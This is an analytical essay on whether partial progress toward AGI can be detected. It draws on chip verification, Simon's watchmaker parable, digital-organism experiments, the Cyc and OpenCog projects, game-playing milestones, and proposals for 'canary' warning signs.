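Engineers cannot test everything. A circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers, the size the 4004 handled, has 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer can try them all in an instant. A 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ pairs, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years. Engineers therefore measure coverage, which includes the share of the logic description their tests have exercised and the number of situations they have tested from a list drawn up in advance, such as an interruption that arrives in the middle of a division.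 Later they load the design onto chips whose circuits they can rearrange after manufacture. This prototype is much slower than the final chip will be, but it runs real software, so the team can watch an operating system start up before the processor is manufactured.

This checking, called verification, takes about half the time on a project. In the latest industry survey, the *2026 Functional Verification Study* by Siemens, which sells verification software, participants who design chips for manufacture put the share at 49%. Only 5% of them said the first version back from the factory was good enough to go into production, down from 14.4% in 2024. In the 2024 survey, 75% of projects were behind schedule, up from a historical two-thirds, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

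The 5% is less bad than it sounds, because a chip that fails this test usually still runs, though with faults serious enough to require another version. Few are completely dead, as the first 4004s were. Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four further versions. The figure also comes from only 320 people, many of them working on processors and AI chips, and Siemens changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so part of the fall from around 30% in older surveys may not be real. Still, engineers who have a specification, a simulator and a running prototype usually miss something. They are much better at predicting that a chip will run than at predicting that it will have no serious faults.

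Many of the faults begin with the specification. Schirrmeister attributes 70% of the repeat versions to design errors that followed changes to it. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes products that fail because their parts interact in ways nobody had written down, even though every block is correct and the software starts up on the prototype. Harry Foster, who runs the survey, told Semiconductor Engineering that AI chips now behave in ways engineers do not know how to describe, which makes them very hard to verify.

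AGI has this problem throughout. Each of the engineers' checks compares what a design does with what it should do, which someone must first specify. That is easy for an adder. But the definition of AGI as "at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks" describes the results of a finished system, and doesn't specify the correct output of a memory or a planner on its own. A laboratory can test whether its system passes an exam, but it has no similar way to test whether it has built the kind of memory a general intelligence needs, or to measure what percentage of the necessary situations its tests have covered.

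Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, illustrated the value of such checks in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500. In both cases the door stays shut until all ten dials are right, but the thief who hears the clicks knows after the seventh that three are left. Chip engineers are in roughly the position of the thief who hears the clicks. AI researchers get many results that might be signs of progress towards AGI, but they cannot be sure which ones are.

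### The rest of the family

The analogy covers a single chip and leaves out the ones that came before and after it. The 4004 was a feeble processor, but it was good enough for the desk calculator Intel had designed it for. Later chips were good enough for home computers, then for phones, and eventually for training AI models. Each chip was nearly useless to its designers until it was finished, but everyone else could use the previous one. Outsiders therefore had decades of working products to help them judge what was coming. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was already plotting the number of components on a chip in 1965.

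The 4004 was the first of its family, but it had predecessors. Room-sized computers had been running programs for more than twenty years, and the 4004 was a worse computer than many of them, though far smaller and cheaper. So even if AGI is better compared to the 4004 than to its descendants, it could still have working predecessors.

Simon's story about two watchmakers gives a reason to expect families like this. Tempus and Hora both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger group, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies, and an interruption undoes only the one he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part,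 Tempus finishes only about 44 watches in a million attempts, while Hora completes nine out of ten of the assemblies he starts. Simon concluded that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch.

The true figure is about half that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computing course at MIT, shows that Simon had counted the work lost per interruption where he needed the work lost per assembly. If *p* is the chance of an interruption at each part and *k* the number of parts in an assembly, the correct formula for the expected number of steps simplifies to

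((1 − *p*)^(−*k*) − 1) / *p*.

Tempus has one assembly with *k* = 1,000, and Hora has 111 assemblies, each with *k* = 10. The first row of the table below gives Saltzer's result, and the other rows apply the same reasoning to a workshop with fewer interruptions.

| Chance of an interruption at each part | Tempus's steps per watch | Hora's steps per watch | Hora's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 times |
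| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| none | 1,000 | 1,110 | Tempus is slightly faster |

Simon warned against taking his number seriously, and the table shows how much it depends on how often the telephone rings. For a technology, an interruption might be a bankruptcy, a change of government or the departure of the only person who understood the design. Such interruptions are common over decades, so most existing complex technologies will have come together from pieces that could survive on their own. A project with a patron who keeps paying for years, as the Manhattan Project had, is in the bottom rows and can work like Tempus.

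The story also doesn't show that stable parts are useful on their own. Hora's ten-part assemblies don't fall apart, but they can't tell the time, and no customer would buy one. A tested design for an adder is stable in the same sense, since engineers can store it and reuse it in the next processor. Simon's argument therefore gives a reason to expect precursors that last, but it doesn't establish whether they would do anything an outsider could notice.

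### What happens when only the last step pays

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment that directly tested whether useful intermediate steps matter. It used "digital organisms", short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Their ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Organisms that evolved to perform any of nine logic functions ran faster, and harder functions gave larger speed increases. The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks every position where they match.

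EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers rewarded all nine functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU, even though the EQU-only populations produced more different programs on average (about 21 million against 12 million). No particular simpler function was essential, since 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU in further runs where the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions at a time.

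EQU behaved much like a chip, although useful simpler functions led up to it. In the population that Lenski and colleagues followed most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and 35 of them were essential, meaning that replacing any one with a blank destroyed the function. That organism differed from its parent by a single mutation. Anyone watching only for EQU would have seen nothing for 110 mutational steps and then the complete function. But 22 of the 35 instructions also contributed to simpler functions, and across the 23 successful populations, the parent of the first organism to perform EQU could typically already perform seven of the eight simpler functions.

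They would have been a poor guide to when EQU would appear, though. All the populations had the same ancestor and the same rewards, but EQU first appeared after anywhere from 51 to 721 steps, and 27 populations never reached it in the time allowed.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. The reply is fair for biology, but engineers, unlike mutations, can plan ahead. The researchers themselves wrote a 19-instruction program for EQU by hand, with no reward for intermediate steps, because they knew what EQU was and how to break it down. Chip designers likewise work for years on something that is of no use until it is finished. Useful intermediate steps therefore matter most to people who are searching without a full theory.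 AI developers seem closer to that position than chip designers are, because they train systems and then see what those systems can do.

AI Impacts makes a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky, who used a comparison with chimpanzees to argue that a nearly complete AI might achieve little. Evolution does not seem to have selected for the things humans turned out to excel at, but AI developers are aiming at those things. They should therefore be able to make systems that are recognisably humanlike but somewhat worse, and are likely to do so at some point.

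### Whether investment removes the jump

AI Impacts argues that the incentive to cross a threshold leads to heavy spending, which offsets most of the gain. Suppose existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and guns would become a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500. A manufacturer who reached that speed could charge a hundred times as much, so manufacturers would be willing to pursue it even if each gun cost nearly a hundred times more to produce. Bullet speed would jump, but there would be hardly any jump in value for money, because buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price.

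The gun makers in this example know the threshold is 500 metres per second. Intel likewise knew that a processor without a decoder was worthless, so it could budget to finish the design. Investors in AGI do not know where the threshold is, or whether there is one, so most of their money may not fund the decisive work, as Yudkowsky objected to Christiano. That work may also depend on an idea that more money would not produce any sooner. Nobody could have built an atomic bomb in 1935 on any budget, because fission had not been discovered.

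The example also assumes that every gun incurs the extra cost. Software costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so if competition pushed the price down towards the cost of running it, buyers would get most of the hundredfold gain at once. Elsewhere in its review, AI Impacts points out that a new audio player can spread to every computer without causing a jump, because those computers already have one that is slightly worse. It argues that copying can enlarge an existing jump but can hardly create one. That is reassuring only if a slightly worse AGI is already in use, and if the chip analogy holds, there would not be one.

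Even where the argument works, it applies to value for money and does not rule out a large jump in what the technology can do. In AI Impacts' example, bullets may go from 100 to 500 metres per second in one step. A manufacturer may see no discontinuity in its profits, but an army whose armour stops only the slower bullets gets no warning. A government worried about dangerous AI is in the army's position, because it needs to know what the next system will be able to do, whatever it cost to build.

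## Cyc and OpenCog, two projects that expected little to show until late

Chip designers can spend years on something that does nothing because they know exactly what the finished chip must do. Two AI projects required similar patience, but their designers had no such exact knowledge of the finished system. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people type it in, and he expected Cyc to start learning for itself only once it held enough of this knowledge. Ben Goertzel, who proposed cognitive synergy, has led OpenCog since 2008 and argues that an unfinished AGI may have almost nothing to show.

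### Typing in common sense

In the 1970s Lenat had written a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics, starting from 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers and then ran out of interesting things to do. A successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. It designed fleets that won a war-gaming championship two years running, but it too stopped making progress. Lenat concluded that a program with little knowledge soon stops learning, however clever its method.

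Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out the plan in *CYC*, arguing that the more people know, the more they can learn, because they learn something new by finding something similar and noting the differences. A small store of knowledge rarely contains anything similar enough, but with a large one, an engineer could add a fact by copying a related entry and changing a few details. Eventually the program could do much of this itself.

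A program could not learn everyday knowledge from books until it could read, and it could not read well without that knowledge. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the example of police who arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence". Readers know that "they" means the police, and that it would mean the demonstrators if the verb were "advocated", because they know something about both groups. Lenat's solution was to have people write about a million assertions by hand, such as that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He expected that beyond this "critical mass", Cyc would learn from text, and later by running its own experiments.

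His forecasts of when that would happen kept moving.

| Year of forecast | What Cyc would need | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | the content of 30,000 encyclopedia articles, about 150 person-years of work | ready for use from 1993 |
| 1991 | about ten million facts | 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | a little more than the million assertions it already had | great progress in reading and learning within ten years |
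| 2001 | 100 million assertions, many of them from the public | 2007 |

Cyc had its million assertions by 1995, after a hundred person-years of work, but it did not start learning on its own. Lenat wrote that year that he had begun the project knowing it had little chance of success. In *Cyc*, a 2025 retrospective, Liu puts the eventual total at 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

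Cyc did produce a business, Lenat's company Cycorp, which has survived for three decades on government and commercial contracts. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing from an old organisational chart. Two people had sat next to each other years before, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit together know each other. The inference relied on common-sense knowledge, but most of Cyc's known commercial uses resemble what other companies do with ordinary databases and expert systems.

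Even sympathetic observers have had trouble saying what Cyc achieved. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus argues that researchers still have to get machines to reason with common sense, whether or not they do it Lenat's way.

### What Lenat's team could have measured

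Lenat took the phrase "critical mass" from physics, but he had no equivalent of Fermi's *k*. He called the most obvious measure, the number of assertions, a red herring. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations. One general rule that occupations rarely overlap, plus a thousand entries such as "surgeons are doctors", replaced another million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A team could therefore write out the million rules and multiply its count without adding any knowledge.

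The labour needed for each addition would have been a better guide. If Cyc was getting close to learning on its own, each addition should have taken people less and less work. Lenat's 1995 figures come to about 10,000 assertions per person-year, and Liu's totals for the whole project come to about 15,000, a small improvement for a system that was supposed to take over the work. Additions took much less labour after about 2015, but by then many of them may have been customers' business rules, which are easier to enter than common sense because someone has already written them down.

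Lenat's theory also included a testable claim. He wrote that statistics about which words occur together do not settle what "they" refers to in the sentence about the police. By 2019, the best language models were choosing correctly about 90% of the time on a standard set of such puzzles. They had learned mostly from the statistics of ordinary text, without first being given a million hand-written assertions. People still argue about how much common sense these models have, but Lenat was wrong that a program needed it before it could learn from text. His team followed his theory for decades, and it was their main reason for expecting little until late.

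### Six components out of ten

Goertzel makes a more general case for patience. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), Goertzel and Wigmore ask why researchers can agree on several reasonable tests for a finished AGI but on none for a project that is a quarter or half of the way there. Goertzel had noted the same difficulty in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), where he proposed tests based on preschool and on online courses.

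Their explanation starts with cognitive synergy, the idea that general intelligence depends on components that help one another. OpenCog has several kinds of memory, each with its own learning process. Goertzel later tried to make the idea precise in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), which defines synergy in terms of processes that help each other when they get stuck. For example, a planner that considers ten possible actions at each of eight steps faces 100 million sequences. If a memory of a similar problem supplies the first five steps, only 1,000 remain. Either component is nearly useless without the other.

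Goertzel and Wigmore give the example of a human-level AGI that needs ten components. With eight, the system is dramatically impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. The parts in the earlier ten-part calculation failed independently, whereas here the remaining parts work badly because others are missing. Goertzel and Wigmore do not claim that anyone has a list of the required components, or that there is only one such list. Another design might need seven components and be badly impaired with five.

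This alone would not rule out intermediate tests, because a badly impaired system might still do better than anything else. They therefore add a stronger assumption, called tricky cognitive synergy, that for any given task, some much simpler program does much better than the six-component system. They find this plausible because a component that must cooperate with many others has to be more flexible than one that works alone, and is harder to build. They say this matches their experience with OpenCog.

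Suppose that on some task, such as answering questions about a story, the unfinished six-component system scores 20 out of 100 and the simpler, narrow program scores 60. If the pass mark is 20 or lower, both pass, so a pass is no sign of progress toward AGI. If it is above 20 but no higher than 60, only the narrow program passes. If it is above 60, both fail. No pass mark admits the unfinished AGI and excludes the narrow program. Choosing another task does not help, because the assumption covers every task.

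This argument has a gap when a test consists of many tasks. The assumption gives us a simple program for each task, but not one simple program for all of them. If each narrow program takes a tenth of the work that went into the six-component system, covering a hundred tasks takes ten times as much work as building that system. If the examiners keep the tasks secret, nobody can write the programs in advance. Russell Wallace made a similar point on a mailing list after the post appeared, saying that a test of general ability has to contain many different tasks. Goertzel answered this line of argument by saying that the ranking of systems would depend on how much weight each task got.

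He could have given a better answer by pointing out that a system that can hardly do anything will also fail a broad secret test. Such a test would exclude the narrow programs but still show no progress at six components, though it might show some at eight. The test would be useful, but it would give warning only when most of the work was finished.

### Coffee, stories and unfamiliar games

Goertzel and Wigmore named four tests. Some researchers thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass them, while others thought a narrow program could. They wrote that the only way to find out who was right was for many people to try hard for a long time, and fifteen years later we have some results.

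Language models have done best at understanding stories and the school reading curriculum. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing half of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Later models can also interpret pictures, as the early school books require. Nobody seems to have put a model through the whole curriculum in order, but a current one would probably have little trouble with the comprehension questions.

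For video games, the answer depends on how unfamiliar the game is. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on 57 Atari games, but only after long, separate training on each. Google's Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* in 2025 with help from extra software, and its training text must have included many guides to the game. The best systems of 2026 can work out many small puzzle games they have never seen, which is much closer to what the test was meant to require.

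The coffee test, which comes from a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, is the furthest from being solved. A robot has to go into an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and the equipment, and make a cup of coffee. In 2025 Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, showed one robot tidying kitchens in homes new to it and another making espresso for hours at a machine it had practised on. Neither robot had to do the whole task, and there seems to be no well-documented pass of the full test.

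The reading results do not fit the tricky assumption well. Researchers spent decades writing special programs to understand stories, but the systems that learned to do it well were broad ones that also translate, write code and answer questions about medicine. Goertzel could reply that a language model is still narrow in the way that matters, or that it is nearer to a finished AGI than to a six-component one. Either reply might be right, but if a supporter can choose between them after seeing the result, the assumption did not predict much.

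Goertzel's view of the Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing a large piece of Wikipedia, has aged in a similar way. When a commenter, Josh Jordan, asked about it, Goertzel answered that small gains would come from tweaking the statistics of existing compressors, that dramatic gains would need something like a human mind, and that there might be nothing feasible in between. Compressing text and predicting it are nearly the same task. If a program gives the correct word a probability of one in eight, the word takes three bits to store, and a higher probability reduces the number of bits. Language models came from improving that kind of prediction, so a good deal was feasible in between. But Goertzel was largely right about the prize itself, whose winners have mostly been refined compressors. The prize limits computing power and counts the size of the program, which keeps large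 language models out.

### A map of the ground between

Goertzel was also one of twelve researchers who tried to chart intermediate progress. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) presents the results of a 2009 workshop. The researchers used two theories of child development to arrange seven scenarios, including video games, preschool, reading and the coffee test. They also listed 14 broad areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction, and suggested giving a system a few dozen related tasks in a setting its builders had not seen.

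They saw that a team might cheat by writing a separate program for each task and a switch to choose between them. Their main defence was to include tasks that require learning. They thought the coffee test would be especially hard to cheat on, because the easiest way to pass it would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. They estimated that a ten-year-old could pass the test in most homes after a week of practice.

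Adams and colleagues declined to say in what order an AI should acquire these abilities, since different approaches started with different ones. That was wise. Language models did well on university exams before robots could reliably do chores a ten-year-old could do in an unfamiliar kitchen, so using the map to estimate an AI's mental age would have been misleading.

They did offer a rough scale. Performing well on tasks from 25% of the areas, in several scenarios, would show interesting progress, 50% would show very substantial progress, and 90% would mean the system's creators were almost there. They admitted that the percentages were not rigorous. The scale counts areas of competence, while Goertzel's claim that a system with eight of ten components is dramatically impaired counts components, so the two can be consistent. If synergy is real, a system that does well in half the areas may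 already have nearly all its components. Its score could stay close to zero for years and then rise quickly from 25% to 90%.

### Hidden progress or none

Goertzel and Wigmore say that they have proved nothing and offer only qualitative arguments, and that they would celebrate if someone found a good test. They conclude that researchers should not worry much about a lack of impressive intermediate results. This argument is risky because researchers whose project is making no progress can make it too.

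Suppose someone thinks OpenCog has a 10% chance of being on the right path, and several years pass without an impressive result. Assume for simplicity that a project on the wrong path never produces one. If a project on the right path had an 80% chance of producing one by then, the estimate should fall to about 2%. If Goertzel and Wigmore are correct and that chance was only 5%, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%. Their argument limits how far confidence should fall, but it gives no reason for confidence to rise.

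Expecting little to show until late can explain a project's lack of results only until the project's own deadline. In a 2006 talk, Goertzel suggested that ten years might be enough to reach a positive singularity if people really, really tried. Twenty years later, his team has rebuilt OpenCog as a new system, Hyperon, and has not produced an AGI. He can fairly reply that few people tried his approach. Lenat had less of an excuse, since he had steady funding and missed several dates he had set himself.

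Evidence from inside a project could be more useful. In the comments on the 2011 post, Goertzel pointed out that developers can look inside an AGI, make small changes and watch the effects, which doctors can rarely do with a brain. His 2017 definition suggests checking whether the components help one another. For example, a team could give the planner a thousand problems, with and without help from memory, and count how many it solves and how much computing it uses. If the components do help one another, the difference should be large and should grow as the team connects more of them. If the difference is small, or the components interfere with each other, the project is in trouble. The team could also write down the improvement it expects before connecting each new component.

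Good results would distinguish a project that is making hidden progress from one that is only waiting, without the public tests that Goertzel and Wigmore distrust. They would not prove that the project was close to AGI, because six components can work well together while nobody knows how to build the other four.

Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, suggested asking how a system acquired its abilities. A coffee-making robot would interest him only if it could show a history of learning such skills. Goertzel objected that someone could program in the finished skill and have the machine reveal it gradually. This might fool a visitor, but not anyone who could read the code.

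### Brains and models with parts removed

Goertzel and Wigmore compare an unfinished AGI to a brain, and remark that two thirds of a human brain may not be much use. But even half a brain can be very useful. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had this operation as children. They found the usual brain networks in the remaining hemisphere, with stronger connections than usual between different networks, and all six had good language skills. These were unusually successful cases, and many other patients have serious intellectual disabilities, often because of the disease that made the operation necessary.

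The effect of losing half the brain depends on which half is lost and at what age. The two hemispheres contain similar sets of parts, so a child who loses one keeps at least one of most parts. An adult who loses the left hemisphere usually loses most of their language, and damage to a small area of the brainstem can leave a person in a coma. The patient known as H.M. is closer to the case of a single missing component. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides, and afterwards he could not form lasting memories of new facts or events. He kept his intelligence, his language and many of his older memories, so he was barely impaired on some tasks, but he was severely disabled on others and needed someone to look after him for the rest of his life.

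Researchers have done similar things to language models, which process text through a stack of layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues deleted blocks of neighbouring layers, mostly from the later part of the stack, then gave the models a little extra training. Scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed until between a fifth and a half of the layers were gone, depending on the model, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The models' ability to predict text declined much more gradually. As with the chain reaction, measuring the right quantity would have shown a steady change instead of a sudden one.

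These experiments are weaker evidence against cognitive synergy than they look. The layers of a language model are many copies of one design, so deleting some of them is more like shortening a chain than removing the planner from a mind. The remaining layers were also trained alongside the deleted ones. When a child loses one hemisphere, the other has years to reorganise, and the child has a working body and people who talk to them. Builders who have made six components out of ten have none of these advantages, because their components have never been part of a working whole.

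Removing parts can mislead in the other direction too. A finished system may fail when it loses a part even if earlier versions were useful without it, as with the digital organisms of Lenski and colleagues. A stone arch stands without the wooden frame that held it up during construction, but nobody could have built it without the frame.

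## Chess, Go and other milestones named in advance

Goertzel and Wigmore doubted that any test could show partial progress toward AGI. Since the 1950s, more hopeful researchers have named particular feats, such as beating the world chess champion, as milestones on the way. Computers have now achieved enough of these feats for us to check how useful they were as early signs of AGI.

### The machine that beat Kasparov

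Chess seemed a good milestone because people who play it well have to plan ahead. Ensmenger (2011) writes in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that many people had long taken skill at chess as a strong sign of general intelligence. In 1958 Herbert Simon and two colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty.

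Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, was more careful. He wrote in 1950 that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

A basic chess program tries every legal move, every reply to it, and so on for a fixed number of turns. It scores each final position and works backwards, assuming each player chooses their best move. With about 38 legal moves per turn, looking twelve turns ahead produces about 9 × 10¹⁸ positions. Programs can skip most of them, because once they find a reply that refutes a move, they do not need to check the other replies. A program that always tried the best moves first would have to score only about six billion positions.

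Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this method with 480 chips designed only for chess. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that it averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. In three minutes it could look about twelve turns ahead along every line of play, and further along the most forcing lines. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human champion's speed at two positions a second.

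Deep Blue's chips scored a position by detecting about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook with no pawns in its way, and adding up their values. The team had set most of these values by hand. After Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, they decided the search was good enough and spent most of the following year improving the scoring, partly to fix weaknesses Kasparov had exposed. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½.

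Hardly any of this work was useful outside chess. The chips could not even have played draughts. The match therefore showed mainly that a machine could beat the world champion without general intelligence, which many AI researchers already suspected. *The Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence Research* (1991) complained that AI researchers had little appreciation for computer chess, partly because brute force worked so well. Ensmenger argues that the race to win tournaments drew researchers away from ideas with wider uses. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said after the match that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

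The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a more general objection, which he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. They objected to what they called the first-step fallacy, the belief that early success with part of a problem means that more of the same will solve the rest. Dreyfus wrote in 2012 that someone who climbs a hill cannot be sure of reaching the sky by climbing further.

Dreyfus's objection fits Deep Blue well, but it does not help us recognise a real first step. The Wrights' 1902 glider was also a limited early success, and they knew it was a step towards powered flight because they could calculate what a powered machine would still need. Without a theory like theirs, researchers can at least check whether a method that solved one problem also solves others.

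### What was different about Go

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, and nobody had managed to write a good rule for scoring positions by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned one. DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong players, using 30 million positions, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo searched through possible moves, using the first network to decide which ones to consider and the second to help score the resulting positions. When it beat the European champion in 2015, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

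The method also worked on other problems. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single algorithm to reach a superhuman level at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting with only the rules of each. In 2024 DeepMind combined AlphaZero's way of learning with a language model to make AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. By this standard, AlphaGo was better evidence of progress toward AGI than Deep Blue, though it did not show how much further there was to go.

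The Computer History Museum cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who called the AlphaGo match China's "Sputnik moment" and argued that it led the country to invest billions of dollars in AI.

### Smoke under the door

Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. Only one in ten did when seated with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky attributed this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so people can leave without embarrassment.

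Yudkowsky claims that no event short of a running AGI will make it common knowledge that it is time to act, meaning that everyone is convinced and can see that the others are too. He separately claims that even someone who doesn't mind looking foolish cannot tell from the available signs whether AGI is two years away or twenty.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for the claim about evidence. When AGI arrives depends on the people who know most, but everyone else tends to judge by what they know themselves, as most physicists outside the Manhattan Project had to in 1942. Researchers also judge how hard AGI is by how hard their work is with today's tools, but those tools improve. He estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.

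His most interesting reason is that people are unsure how hard various feats are, so the first ones machines achieve will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Suppose researchers name ten feats and think each needs 50 units of general progress in AI. They are right on average, but the true requirements are spread evenly at random between 0 and 100. The easiest of the ten will need only about 9 units on average. When a machine achieves it, researchers who trust their estimate will think the field has made 50 units of progress.

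This argument gets weaker as machines achieve more of the feats. In the same example, the fifth feat needs about 45 units on average and the last about 91. A single surprising success is therefore weak evidence of general progress, but success at nearly everything on a varied list is strong evidence, provided that researchers wrote the list beforehand and did not build a special machine for each item.

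Yudkowsky expected that people would still not know how many insights were missing after the next breakthrough, or the one after that. This is like rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, even the last, the expected number of rolls left is 20. But the comparison works only if no visible progress accumulates, and Fermi's team could see *k* rising toward 1.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles like Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators. Yudkowsky took their hesitation as a sign that confident statements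 about AGI were not based on any real model. The Winograd prediction held, though only just, since language models reached about 90% in 2019. The experts could evidently make a cautious forecast over two years, which is much easier than forecasting AGI over decades.

The claim about evidence could be false even if the claim about common knowledge is true. In the summer of 1942 Fermi's team had good evidence that a pile would work, and almost nobody else knew. Even if the team had published this evidence, other physicists might have argued about it for months.

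The claim about common knowledge has held up better so far. Yudkowsky made an exception for a running AGI, but when Huang declared that AGI had arrived, people disagreed even about whether it had. However, Yudkowsky also expected that saying AGI was ten years away would become respectable only very near the end. Hassabis now says two to three years without damaging his reputation, so either the end is near or such forecasts became respectable earlier than Yudkowsky expected.

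He also wrote that an AI that seemed pretty smart in conversation would already be an AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation to many people in 2022, but few experts called it an AGI. So conversation, his example of a sign that would come too late, was another feat whose difficulty people had overestimated.

### Canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to name better signs in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air, and listed four:

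- AI that formulates its own learning problems, by deciding what it needs to learn and how
- self-driving cars as good as human drivers
- AI doctors that can interview patients and handle unexpected complications
- AI that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. He left out Go because people had done most of the work of framing the problem, and because AlphaZero's scope had hardly broadened since 2017. AlphaProof has since weakened his second reason, although DeepMind needed a language model and a lot of new engineering to build it.

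Etzioni wrote that if a canary died, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a blog post that reprints the essay with a critic's comments, objects that human-level AI would be close by then and that making it safe might take many years. The critic reads too much into the essay, since Etzioni never said how close AGI would be. But Etzioni gave no reason to expect ample time.

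AI reached the conversation milestone within three years. It is harder to judge whether it has reached the other three. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have in the same places, but the taxis keep to areas the company has chosen and mapped. In a study by Google, specialist doctors rated its AI above family doctors on most measures, but the consultations were by text and the patients were actors. AI agents can now plan and run machine-learning experiments, but people usually set the questions. People who agree about all these facts can still disagree about whether these three milestones have been reached, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

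In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a method for choosing signs that relies less on one person's intuition. Experts list the milestones they think AI must reach, then draw an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. A milestone makes a good canary if it has many outgoing arrows or is a bottleneck, the only way to reach something important. For example, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that a system may need to handle abstract concepts before it can reason about things it cannot observe, and may need to reason about such things before it can reason about causes.

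They tried the method on human-level AI, using interviews in which 25 experts had described the main limitations of existing systems. They drew the arrows themselves, so the resulting map is an illustration and not an expert consensus. It gave them three candidates:

| Candidate canary | What it means | What it might unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled representations | keeping separate features of the world separate, and tracking which belongs to what | grammar, mathematical reasoning, concepts, flexible memory |
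| Flexible memory | storing knowledge, recognising when it applies and reusing it | continual learning, revising old beliefs |
| Positing unobservables | using ideas that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | reasoning about causes |

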